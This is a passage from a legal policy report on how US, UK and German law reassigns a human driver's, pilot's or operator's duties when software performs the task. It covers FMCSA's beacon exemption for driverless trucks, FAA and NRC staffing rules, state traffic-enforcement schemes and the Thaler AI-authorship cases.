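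Aurora sued the agency, arguing that the denial was holding back driverless trucking. In October 2025, under a new administration, FMCSA gave the company a waiver, and Aurora said it planned to drop the lawsuit. The dispute seems to have ended without a court deciding whether the denial was reasonable.

A waiver gives less relief than an exemption. The statute limits it to three months and to "nonemergency and unique events", and FMCSA does not have to invite public comment first. The first waiver ran from October 10, 2025 to January 9, 2026. In *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025), FMCSA promised to reissue it unless a violation or a safety problem arose. FMCSA reissued it in January, April and July, and the July reissue, *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), extended the relief to October 9. The four consecutive waivers gave Aurora a year of relief, although a truck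 stopping on the shoulder is hardly a unique event. FMCSA asked for comments on a longer exemption only after the first six months.

The terms addressed several of the objections from 2024. The waiver specified the beacons' color, brightness and position, including a height of at least 100 inches above the ground, and required redundant power sources. Companies had to report any crash within five days if the beacons were on or should have been on. They also had to file data on how often, where and why the beacons came on. The trucks had to stay mainly on interstate highways and could not carry passengers or hazardous materials.

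FMCSA kept the human licensing categories as limits on what the software could drive. A trucker needs an extra endorsement to drive a tank truck or to pull two trailers, and the waiver barred any trip that would have required such an endorsement "if a human driver were present".

Any other company in the industry could still use the waiver by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it had suitable beacons and would follow the terms. It could start after one business day even if FMCSA had not replied. Kodiak Robotics, a competitor of Aurora, used the waiver this way. While the waiver was in force, states could not enforce conflicting rules against these companies in interstate commerce. It therefore had a wider effect than NHTSA's exemption for Zoox, which still needed state permission to charge fares.

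Aurora then applied for a full exemption. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the company submitted the same two studies and its record from the first waiver. Over three months, 34 trucks had traveled more than 500,000 miles, the beacons had worked without a fault, and no truck had been in a collision while stopped with them on.

The high mileage has little bearing on the beacons, which matter only when a truck has stopped. The beacons were on for a total of nearly ten hours. Zero collisions in ten hours is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one every three or four hours, which would be catastrophic. FMCSA had received no crash reports under any of the waivers by April, and later months must have added some hours of beacon use. Still, crashes into stopped trucks are so rare that a fleet of this size would need a long time to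 show whether beacons prevent them as well as triangles do. A better test would compare beacons, triangles and no device on sharp curves. FMCSA had found in 2024 that roughly this evidence was missing.

FMCSA granted the exemption anyway, from October 7, 2026 to October 7, 2031 (Cruz, 2026, *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*). The beacons must come on within five minutes, instead of the ten the waiver allowed, and the companies must report every year. OOIDA objected that the evidence did not reflect the range of weather, light, traffic and roads that trucks encounter. Other groups repeated the concern about hills and curves and added that a trailer might block the lights.

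FMCSA concluded that Aurora's studies and test data, together with the new conditions, ensured at least the same level of safety. It also emphasized that nobody would have to leave the truck and place triangles in traffic, a benefit it had set aside in 2024. The change is partly justified because Aurora's new request also covered Level 4 trucks with a human driver present, but the benefit still does not exist for a truck with nobody in the cab. The new conditions respond well to the complaint that FMCSA did not know what it was approving, but do much less to address the complaint about curves.

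Aurora told FMCSA that it had 109 heavy trucks, expected more than 200 equipped with Level 4 systems by the end of 2026, and could have thousands operating under the exemption within five years. It also suggested extending the exemption to ordinary trucks with human drivers. If beacons are as good as triangles, there seems to be little reason to allow them only on automated trucks, and amending the rule would be tidier than exempting one kind of vehicle.

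The dispute was only about what happens after a truck stops. FMCSA did not require proof that Aurora's software drives as safely as a trucker, because the exemption test compares safety with and without the rule in question. The Truck Safety Coalition and its allies had raised this issue in 2023, pointing out that no performance standards existed for automated trucks.

### The Fong bill

Congress could settle the matter faster than FMCSA. The *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), a House bill from Representative Vince Fong of California, would let trucks at Level 4 or above operate across state lines without a human driver, either on board or remote. The Secretary of Transportation would have until September 30, 2027, to amend FMCSA's rules so that those that "reasonably apply only to a human driver" do not apply when the software is driving and no human driver is on board. The bill lists rules on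 hours of service, drug testing, electronic logs, commercial licenses and physical qualifications.

This avoids the absurd result of drug-testing software, without classifying the software as a driver. It resembles NHTSA's equipment condition, except that it depends on who is driving. The listed rules are the easy cases because each guards against a human weakness or checks a human skill. The bill lets the department decide whether only a human driver can reasonably check the cargo and, if so, who should do it in the driver's place.

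The bill doesn't require another person to oversee the truck in the driver's place. It defines "remote assistance" as information or advice that a distant person gives a truck when its software encounters a confusing situation, but it doesn't require companies to provide any. It would also forbid regulations that "unduly" burden companies that operate automated trucks, which could make a later requirement for remote staff harder to defend. The motor carrier would presumably remain answerable under the existing rules for carriers, but the driver's personal duties would disappear because the bill doesn't assign them to anyone else.

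The bill's clause on beacons is loose. It would have FMCSA's rules applied as if they permitted beacons "as proposed by the Exemption Application" of March 2023, which FMCSA rejected because it didn't specify the device. The exemption of October 2026 is much stricter, and a court might have to decide which version governs if Congress passed the bill as written. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

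### Drones and the pilot who need not fly

The FAA avoided much of this difficulty through its original definition of the human's role. Small drones fly mainly under Part 107 of its regulations, which dates from 2016. Every flight needs a "remote pilot in command", a person who holds an FAA certificate and is directly responsible for the flight. The drone may follow a programmed route by itself as long as the pilot can direct it when necessary to comply with the rules. Part 107 defines the pilot by responsibility and the ability to intervene, whereas NHTSA's definition of a driver depended on a seat behind a steering control. Software could therefore take over flying the drone without raising any doubt about who the pilot was.

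Drones are hard to operate at scale because a remote pilot may command only one aircraft at a time and must normally keep it in sight or have an observer do so. The FAA can waive these limits if an applicant shows that it can operate safely under the waiver's terms. But the requirement for a remote pilot in command is not on the list of provisions the FAA can waive. A company that inspects power lines could therefore get a waiver for one pilot to handle several drones, but not for a fleet with no pilot.

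In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for drone flights beyond visual range, which would not require individuals to hold a pilot certificate. The company would hold an FAA permit, or a certificate for larger and riskier operations, and would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for its flights as a whole. Flight coordinators would monitor the aircraft and intervene when necessary, mostly through simple commands instead of manual flying. A final rule could divide these roles differently.

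The FAA's proposal would transfer duties from the pilot to the company and the people it appoints. To ensure safety, the FAA relies heavily under Part 107 on one person's knowledge and on keeping drones small and in sight. The proposal would have it rely instead on the manufacturer's declaration that the aircraft meets accepted technical standards, and on limits on where and how the company flies.

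This makes sense if one coordinator is watching dozens of aircraft, because an individual pilot certificate would give the FAA little assurance about any particular flight. The company also chooses the software and decides how many aircraft each person watches. But the FAA would no longer directly check the competence of the people who monitor the flights. Their employer would train them, and it saves money by giving each coordinator more aircraft.

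### Reactors and the operator with nothing to do

Nuclear law has the strictest human requirement of the three. The Atomic Energy Act defines an operator as "any individual who manipulates the controls" of a nuclear facility and directs the NRC to license operators. The NRC's Part 50 allows only licensed operators to work the controls of a power reactor and requires one to be at the controls whenever it is running. A plant with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. Under Part 55, each must pass medical and written examinations and an operating test.

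Automatic systems can already shut a reactor down on their own. The operators watch the plant, handle what the automatic systems don't, and sometimes have to decide that the rules are wrong for the situation. Part 50 allows a plant to depart from its license conditions in an emergency if protecting the public immediately requires it, but a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. Other provisions may apply if an accident is so bad that the operators have left. The senior operator's duty would be difficult to write into software in advance, because it exists for situations that weren't foreseen when the license conditions were written.

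The NRC has relaxed its staffing minimums where designers could show that fewer people were enough. NuScale, which designs small reactors, planned to run up to 12 of them from a single control room, which the ordinary staffing table doesn't cover. It tested crews in a simulator to see whether they could manage normal running and accidents across all the units. Based on these trials of human performance, the NRC accepted a special staffing requirement when it certified the design in 2023. Neither Waymo nor Aurora had to supply such trials for driving.

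The NRC's October 2024 proposal for Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, would have made this approach general. Each plant would submit its own staffing plan, backed by an analysis of the tasks its staff must perform. A plant could use "generally licensed" operators if its designer showed that it would stay within safety limits during an accident without any human action, and that human error could not defeat the features responsible. These operators would be licensed by meeting requirements set out in the rule. The plant would run their training and examinations, and the NRC would not examine each operator individually. The final wording of these provisions may differ from the proposal.

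Even for these reactors, whose designers would already have shown that nobody needs to act, the NRC proposed to keep a licensed human who would monitor the plant and be able to shut it down. One reason is that the statute was written on the assumption that there are operators to license. A better reason is that a safety analysis covers only the accidents that analysts thought of. The human is an inexpensive precaution against the others, though someone who almost never has to intervene may not be ready when needed.

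### How the three compare

Three of the four jobs for a required human appear in these regimes, and the agencies have treated them differently. None of the regimes requires a human so that an affected person can have a human decision.

| | Trucks (FMCSA) | Drones (FAA) | Reactors (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performing the task | Software drives; beacons replace the hand-placed triangles | Software may already fly under Part 107 | Automatic systems do more; the 2024 proposal allowed designs that need no human action in an accident |
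| Overseeing | The beacon waivers did not require a remote overseer; the Fong bill would not either | Moves from a certified pilot to company flight coordinators (2025 proposal) | Kept, with lighter licensing for the safest designs (2024 proposal) |
| Answering for the result | Company certifies compliance and reports crashes | Moves from the pilot to the company and its supervisor (2025 proposal) | Kept, shared by the plant and its licensed operators |
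| Safety showing | Beacons likely to be as safe as triangles | Aircraft meets accepted standards; company stays within operating limits (2025 proposal) | Simulator trials for smaller crews; proof that the plant is safe without human action for lighter licensing (2024 proposal) |
| Legal route | Waivers, then a five-year exemption; general rule still pending in September 2026 | New set of rules | Special rule for one design, then a new set of rules |

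## How have legislatures reassigned the driver's duties?

In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Nobody was in the driver's seat, and California gave officers no way to ticket a company for a moving violation, so they told Waymo about the error and let the car go.

Most traffic rules bind the driver personally, so when software drives, someone else has to pay the fine, keep up the insurance and deal with the police. Legislatures could not have solved this just by calling the software the driver. When NHTSA did that for Google, federal law already made the manufacturer responsible for certifying the car, whoever drove it. An agency's interpretation cannot ordinarily impose a penalty on a person the text never mentions, but a legislature can do so through a duty transfer. Several have, though they have assigned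 the duties to different people.

### Texas tries two answers

The Texas Legislature (2017) at first treated the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, "solely" for judging compliance with traffic law. It also treated the system as licensed. Treating the owner as the operator gave the police a person to ticket, but if a customer bought the car while the developer kept the rights to the software, it was unclear which of them owned the "system".

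The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) replaced this with two rules. When the ADS is engaged, it "is the operator of the vehicle", so a court can compare the software's driving with what the law requires of an operator. Any ticket, however, goes to the vehicle's owner or, if a company is running the car under a state authorization, to the company that holds the authorization. The bill also stopped treating the software as if it had a license and instead lets the car operate without a licensed human.

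The first rule applies to any ADS from Level 3 upward, but the rule on tickets applies only to cars capable of Level 4 or 5. A Level 3 system drives itself only while a human is ready to take over when prompted. So in a Level 3 car, the software is the operator and the section names nobody to receive the ticket. A Texas court might well hold the person in the driver's seat responsible, but the wording doesn't make that easy.

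Texas law divides the driver's other duties among cars, companies and people. A car may not drive itself on Texas roads without the liability coverage or self-insurance required for its type of vehicle. A company that wants to carry goods or passengers without a human driver must give the state police a plan that explains how to reach a "fleet support specialist", how to tow the car and how to tell whether the software is driving. After a collision, the duties in the state's crash law fall on the car, "a person on behalf of" the car, or any human driver. The car can stop at the scene, but the statute does not settle who must do what the car can't, such as help an injured cyclist.

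The company also needs the authorization itself, a requirement that became enforceable on May 28, 2026, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The application is free, and an authorization does not expire. The company or the manufacturer states that the cars can obey traffic law and stop safely on their own if the system fails, and the department must approve any complete application. Operating commercially without an authorization is a crime, and each day is a separate offense.

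### Why naming the software is not enough

Florida's legislature went further than Texas's in a 2019 amendment, under which an engaged ADS "shall be deemed to be the operator" of the vehicle, whether or not a person is inside. It went less far on traffic tickets, because that section doesn't specify who receives them when the ADS is the operator. Florida also requires at least $1 million of liability coverage for driverless cars in ride-hailing service.

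Software has no money and cannot appear in court, so no one can collect a fine from it. A prosecutor would need another provision that makes the owner or the developer liable for what the software did, and courts tend to read penal laws narrowly. Florida's rule applies "unless the context otherwise requires", which might let a judge decide that a provision about fines must mean a person. The judge would still have to decide which person, since the owner, the developer and the company that dispatched the car could each arguably qualify.

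The gap is limited mainly to public enforcement. A person injured by the car can still sue the companies involved for negligence or for selling a defective product, and after a serious crash the lawsuit usually matters far more than the ticket. But most traffic violations hurt nobody and so lead to no lawsuit. If the police cannot act on those violations either, the law loses its usual means of correcting bad driving before someone gets hurt.

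### Companies that must answer for the software

The Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act, a 2019 model statute that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for US states to adopt, creates a legal role called the "automated driving provider". A company with a suitable connection to the technology, such as one that helped develop the system, declares itself the provider for particular vehicles. It is then responsible for traffic violations while those vehicles drive themselves. A car without a provider is not allowed to drive itself on public roads.

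The model act and the Texas rule have much the same effect on a robotaxi company that owns its fleet and wrote its software. But if a family buys a self-driving car in Texas, the family gets the ticket for a decision made by software it cannot inspect or change. Under the model act, the ticket goes to the provider, which can fix the fault in every car that runs the same software.

Texas's choice has some practical advantages. An officer can find a car's owner from its license plate, and the owner remains answerable even if the developer goes bankrupt. Under the model act, a provider's bankruptcy could leave thousands of families with cars that are no longer allowed to drive themselves. That is harsh on the owners, though it may be right if nobody is maintaining the software.

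Since July 1, 2026, a California officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" under Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, normally within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine of its own, but the department can use it as a record of the software's mistakes when deciding whether to restrict or suspend the company's permit.

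The California law also addresses a human driver's duty to obey a police officer who waves traffic away from a fire. Manufacturers must maintain a telephone line for emergency services and direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an electronic order from officials to clear it.

### Britain protects the person in the seat

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's role more thoroughly than any of the US laws. Before a vehicle may legally drive itself in Great Britain, the government must authorize it, and a company, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity", must accept responsibility for how it drives. The company must be of good repute and have the money to meet its obligations. The government must also set safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

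Some authorized cars will still have a person in the driver's seat who can take over. This person, the "user-in-charge", has immunity from offenses arising from how the car drives itself. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. For most other purposes, the user-in-charge still counts as the driver and must, for example, make sure the car is insured and roadworthy.

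The British Act's immunity addresses the risk that a company could tell customers they may look away from the road, then leave them legally liable for doing so. The Act removes the driver's liability only where an authorized company has taken on responsibility for the driving. Texas's Level 3 rule may also protect the person in the seat, since it makes the software the operator, but it doesn't assign that person's responsibility to anyone else.

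If no one in the car is in charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. The regulator can order the authorized company or the operator to correct a problem, fine either one, or suspend its permission. Giving the regulator false safety information, or withholding safety information, is a crime, and the offense is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. This part of the Act is partly a substitute for offenses such as dangerous driving, which are poorly suited to a company because it may have made its decisions about the software months before a crash.

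A separate statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers insurance. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim, who does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to bring the whole 2024 scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how firmly the regulator will enforce it.

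### Germany removes the driver and keeps a human

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The act requires these vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person. The supervisor can switch the vehicle off remotely and can approve a maneuver, such as crossing a solid line to get around a blocked lane, when the vehicle cannot resolve a situation by itself.

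The supervisor does not steer or have to watch each vehicle continuously. The vehicle must detect when it has a problem, propose a maneuver to resolve it and request the supervisor's approval. If it can't continue safely, it must stop without waiting for help. In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is a gate for these unusual maneuvers and a switch for the rest of the journey.

The vehicle's registered keeper must maintain it and ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor, and German law already made keepers liable for most injuries their vehicles cause, without proof of fault. The manufacturer must show, among other things, that the vehicle's electronics are secure against attack. Germany has thus kept a human supervisor but placed most of the financial responsibility on the keeper. That seems fair, since a supervisor may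 see only a few seconds of the journey that leads to a claim.

### The treaty that required a driver

Germany and the United Kingdom are parties to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, whose Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. The parties added Article 34bis, which came into force in July 2022, instead of amending the definition of "driver". Under the new article, the requirement for a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and with national legislation on how such vehicles operate.

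Article 34bis does not make the software a driver or name a person to take the driver's place. This omission does less harm in a treaty than it would in a traffic code, because a treaty binds governments, and each government still has to decide whom its police will fine. Countries more or less have to make that decision to use the article, since they cannot rely on it without national legislation on driverless vehicles. The article also applies only within each country's borders, so a car that lawfully drives itself in Germany gets no right from it to do so in France. The United States is not a party to the convention.

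### A driverless car passes a stopped school bus

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has halted with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes of its buses by Waymo cars that school year. Waymo recalled its software the next month to correct the behavior.

Suppose an empty robotaxi does this again in front of a police officer, and no child is hurt. British law has no equivalent rule about school buses, so for Britain, suppose the car drives past a school crossing patrol holding up a stop sign.

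| | Who answers | What follows | If a family owns the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The company that holds the state authorization | A ticket, with a fine of $500 to $1,250 for a first offense | The family gets the ticket |
| California | The manufacturer | A notice that goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, with no fine attached | The manufacturer still gets the notice |
| Great Britain | The authorized company, and the licensed operator if it failed in its own duties | The regulator can investigate, order a correction or impose a fine | The authorized company answers, and the person in the seat is immune |

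Texas has the most familiar procedure and probably the weakest incentive. A $1,250 fine may make a human driver more careful, but it costs a robotaxi company very little. Texas courts can also suspend a human driver's license after a second conviction for passing a school bus. Software has no license, and the nearest equivalent is the company's authorization, which the state can suspend at once if the company fails to keep its paperwork up to date. For bad driving, the state may suspend or restrict the authorization only if a car is not in safe operational condition and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles warns that it is unlikely to act on complaints that don't meet this standard.

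One pass with no child nearby might well fall below that threshold. A pattern of 19 should fit the word "likely" more easily, because all the cars run similar software and would presumably make the same mistake when a child was crossing. Even then, the company gets time to correct the problem before any penalty applies. If it doesn't and later requests a formal hearing, the state must hold one within 60 days of its final decision, or the authorization is automatically reinstated.

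California doesn't fine a manufacturer when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the state's regulator receives every notice about the manufacturer's cars and can look for a pattern. It can also limit where the company may drive, which costs the company far more than a ticket. However, the regulator doesn't have to act on a notice. If it is slow or lenient, a manufacturer whose car illegally passes a school bus faces no penalty, while a human driver would pay a fine. On paper, Britain's regulator can both fine a company and restrict where it drives.

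If the car had hit a child, civil liability would matter more than any of this. In Texas and California the family would probably have to prove negligence or a product defect, which can mean a long dispute over how the software works. In Britain the car's insurer would have to pay first.

### The clause that disappeared from Congress

A federal bill briefly proposed treating the ADS as the driver. In January 2026, Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Under one clause, the ADS "shall be considered to be the driver of a vehicle" whenever it is engaged. The clause was in square brackets, which usually mark undecided wording in a draft bill.

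It had the same gap as the Florida statute, because it named no one to take over the driver's duties. It would also have had less effect than its wording suggests, because the clause sat among definitions that applied only to a few sections of federal vehicle-safety law. A police officer in Austin could not have used it to determine who was driving. It may not have changed the meaning of "driver" in NHTSA's safety standards either, since they have their own definition.

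The draft mainly required manufacturers to produce a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Each manufacturer would have to explain how its ADS obeys local traffic law and how it detects and responds to school buses. Manufacturers would therefore have to think about the Austin problem in advance, but nobody would have to approve their answers before the cars went on sale. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the draft relied on words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient", on which a regulator and a manufacturer could reasonably disagree. Brooks (2026), who heads the Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee that the safety case was a quiz manufacturers would write and grade themselves.

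Brooks also objected that the draft would intrude on the states' control of traffic law, registration and insurance. The driver clause, which he did not discuss, raised a similar difficulty, because a state that writes its own traffic law will want to decide who counts as the driver.

Latta introduced the bill on February 5 as H.R. 7390, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. The introduced version dropped the driver clause and added a passage preserving state authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration and insurance, among other things. The two changes are consistent with each other, but it is only a guess that one led to the other. The bill would still prevent federal standards from requiring controls meant solely for a human driver in a car built only for automated driving, provided its passengers can order a safe stop and get out.

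The new passage leaves unclear whether the bill would override a rule like the one in New York's proposed Take the Wheel Act, which would require a human driver in every vehicle for hire. The bill would stop states from prohibiting the sale of a self-driving car whose manufacturer has prepared a safety case. A rule like New York's would not prohibit any sale, and a state could defend it as a traffic law. A manufacturer would reply that a ban on driverless service destroys most of the market for driverless taxis. The text supports the state somewhat better, but a court would probably have to decide.

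A subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11, five days after its introduction. Dingell, who had withdrawn her sponsorship, voted against it but still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). On May 21 the full committee sent the House 16 bills, including the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). That act contained no major provisions on automated vehicles, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). As of mid-June the committee had reached no bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act, though its leaders hoped to add it to a larger transportation package.

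The main part of that package, the BUILD America 250 Act, takes a different approach to commercial vehicles. It would keep a human on board any automated vehicle that carries mainly children, such as a school bus, and would require anyone who drives a truck remotely to hold the proper license. Peters and colleagues add that time spent monitoring an automated truck would count toward the legal limits on driving hours. The House transportation committee approved the bill 62 to 2, but it had not become law by mid-November. Representative Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair that committee from January, has refused to start over, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). The SELF DRIVE Act and the Fong bill on trucks will both lapse in early January unless they pass first.

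## Can a word written for humans cover a machine?

Until a legislature acts, agencies and courts have to apply existing laws to new machines. A US court deciding whether "driver" covers software will first ask what the word meant when the legislature enacted the statute. How much weight to give the agency's view is a separate question.

### Old meanings and new things

A 1937 statute taxed railroads on "money remuneration" they gave their employees. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this did not include stock options. It reasoned that "money" in 1937 ordinarily meant a medium of exchange, and that stock was not one because people don't ordinarily buy things with it.

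The majority denied that this reading limited the statute to the forms of money used in the 1930s. It reasoned that a word keeps the meaning it had at enactment, but new things can fit that meaning. Few employers, if any, paid wages by electronic transfer in 1937, yet the Court had no doubt that such a transfer counts as money today. Justice Breyer, dissenting, found the word ambiguous. About half of the employees had their options immediately converted to cash and deposited in their bank accounts, which he thought was much like receiving a paycheck.

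A year later, in *New Prime v. Oliveira*, the Court applied the same approach to a truck driver's contract. A 1925 law on arbitration exempts the "contracts of employment" of transport workers, and a trucking company argued that its drivers had no such contracts because they were independent contractors. Mann explains in *Justices uphold arbitration exemption for transportation workers in rare victory* that Justice Gorsuch looked at how people used "employment" in 1925. The word was then more or less a synonym for work, so the driver won. An old meaning can therefore be broader than the modern one. Gorsuch warned that judges who gave old terms new meanings would risk amending statutes without Congress. Justice Ginsburg joined his opinion but added that Congress may design a law to govern changing circumstances.

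Whether "driver" covers software depends on how one states the word's old meaning. If it meant whatever controls a vehicle, it covers driving software, as "money" covers electronic transfers. If it meant a person who controls a vehicle, it excludes software, as "money" excludes stock options. The fact that every driver was human when legislatures wrote the traffic codes doesn't by itself make being human part of the word's meaning, just as the absence of electronic wages in 1937 didn't make paper part of the meaning of "money".

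### Why a machine cannot be an inventor or an author

Courts usually choose between such readings by looking at the rest of the statute. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, has brought them two disputes about whether a word written for humans covers a machine. In 2019 he applied for patents on a flashing beacon and a container with a fractal design, and named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor of both. The same year he tried to register the copyright in a picture and listed another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author.

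The patent case, *Thaler v. Vidal*, was the easier one. Judge Stark wrote the opinion for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases (Stark, 2022). Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something, and the Supreme Court had already held that "individual" in a statute means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. Stark found support for this reading in the act's use of "himself" and "herself" but never "itself". Inventors must also swear that they believe they are the original inventor, a statement Thaler had submitted on DABUS's behalf.

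Thaler pointed out that another section allows "whoever" invents something to obtain a patent. Stark agreed that "whoever" is a broad word that can include companies, but noted that the same section makes patents subject to the act's other conditions, including its definition of an inventor. He dismissed as speculative the argument that patents for AI inventions would encourage innovation, and held that an appeal to purpose could not override clear text in any case.

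The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the D.C. Circuit had more work to do. Judge Patricia Millett's 2025 opinion, which Thaler reproduced in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court, collects seven clues from the act:

- An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, which requires the capacity to own property.
- Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
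- Some of a dead author's rights pass to a widow or widower, children or grandchildren.
- An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document.
- The act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and machines have neither.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work.
- Wherever the act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, with owners who can have them repaired.

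Millett relied on how many provisions would make no sense if the author were a machine. She did not treat any one of these as a requirement. An author need not have children, and in the nineteenth century copyright protected works by married women even though the law barred them from owning the rights.

Millett also relied on history. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, and she inferred that Congress adopted this settled meaning when it passed the current act in 1976. A commission that Congress had set up to study new technology reached the same conclusion because it considered a computer an "inert instrument" like a camera or a typewriter. This is weaker evidence than the text. If the commission excluded computers only because they could do nothing without detailed direction, a machine that needs much less direction might fit the old meaning of "author".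 The text is stronger evidence because its provisions on widows and signatures don't depend on how capable the machine is.

Thaler's best argument was that the act already allows for authors who aren't human. When an employee writes something as part of the job, the employer, often a company, is "considered the author". Millett replied that the word "considered" is critical, because a human creates the work and the law then treats the employer as its author. She reasoned that Congress needed this special wording because the word "author" alone did not cover companies.

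Florida's clause deeming an automated driving system to be the operator works in a similar way. It settles the matter where it applies, but if a state deems software to be the operator only for traffic law, a court may infer that "operator" means a human everywhere else in the state's code.

The Supreme Court has declined to hear either case. It turned down the patent case in 2023 and the copyright case on March 2, 2026, the latter without comment, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, had urged it not to take the copyright case, as IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reported. Earlier, no D.C. Circuit judge had asked for a vote on rehearing that case, according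 to the court's order in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). These refusals leave both rulings in place, but they do not mean that the justices agreed with them. Both appeals courts limited their decisions to works and inventions with no claimed human creator, so a person who uses AI as a tool may still qualify.

### A checklist for other words

The two opinions suggest some questions to ask about any law that requires a driver, an operator or a practitioner. Thaler's statutes grant rights, so neither court discussed licenses or penalties for bad conduct, but these can serve as clues in the same way as heirs and signatures:

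- Does the law define the word, and which noun does the definition use? "Individual" and "natural person" mean a human. "Person" usually includes companies too, but software isn't a legal person, so that noun doesn't obviously help it.
- What else must the same actor do? One can put "software" in place of the word throughout the law, as Millett did with "machine", and see how many provisions become absurd.
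- Whom does the law punish? A fine or a jail term suggests an actor who can pay or go to jail.
- Who can get the license? If applicants must pass a medical examination, the legislature or agency probably had humans in mind.
- What was the requirement for? Purpose helps most when the other answers leave the word open.

| Word and law | Definition | Duties, licenses and penalties | Likely to cover software? |
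|---|---|---|---|
| "Driver" in federal car standards | An "occupant" seated behind the steering control | Controls within reach of hands and feet; no license; the manufacturer is liable | Doubtful until NHTSA amends the definition |
| "Driver" in federal truck rules | "Any person who operates any commercial motor vehicle" | Medical examination, drug tests, rest, commercial license | No, for most of the rules |
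| "Operator" in the Atomic Energy Act | "Any individual who manipulates the controls" | Individual license from the NRC | No |
| "Practitioner" in federal drug law | Must be "licensed by law to administer such drug" | Depends on state licensing | Not while states license only people |
| "Natural person" in any law | A human being | None needed to settle it | No |

NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google is weak on the definition but stronger on the remaining questions, because the car standards neither license nor punish drivers. NHTSA also wrote the definition and can amend it without Congress. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cannot do the same with "operator", because Congress put the word "individual" in the statute.

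The Department of Transportation's 2018 statement that a truck driver need not be human was harder to defend as a reading of the existing rules. That reading might fit the rules on how a truck moves, but it hardly fits the medical rules. An agency could argue that "driver" means software in the driving rules and a human in the medical rules, but courts presume that a word has one meaning throughout a law. Millett relied on that presumption against Thaler.

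### Should words for jobs stretch further?

One can accept both Thaler decisions and still think them a poor guide to "operator". The law gives an author or inventor a valuable right that a person can sell or leave to children, so it is unsurprising that a statute about such a right refers to heirs and signatures. An operator, by contrast, performs a task, and a safety law is mostly about whether the task is done well. On this view "operator" describes a function rather than a status like "author", so the law's purpose should allow the word to cover whatever performs that function.

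In 2021 an Australian judge, Jonathan Beach, extended this kind of reasoning to inventors. He held that DABUS could be an inventor under Australian law, partly because "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher" or "computer" (once a human job), and such nouns can name a person or a thing. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) notes that an appeal court reversed him in 2022. "Driver" and "operator" are also agent nouns, and the argument suits them better than "inventor" because a safety rule need not give the driver any property rights.

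Thaler's petition cites American precedents for applying old words to new technology, but they don't help him much. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that photographs could be "writings" under the Constitution's copyright clause. That decision extended copyright to a new kind of work, but the author was still a person, the photographer. Thaler also quoted a 1968 decision about cable television, in which the Court said it must read old language "in the light of drastic technological change". Millett had cited the same decision against him, for its statement that accommodating new technology is a job for Congress.

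The distinction between function and status seems sound, but the word alone doesn't show which one applies in a given law. In a rule that a control must be within the operator's reach, "operator" describes a function. In the Atomic Energy Act it is closer to a status, which an individual gets by passing examinations and can lose. The truck rules use "driver" in both ways. A law's purpose can reasonably settle the meaning where the text is open, as it arguably was in NHTSA's rule on who may switch on the hazard flashers. After *Thaler v. Vidal*, purpose is unlikely to justify a reading that the law's definition rules out.

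### Can software be a "practitioner"?

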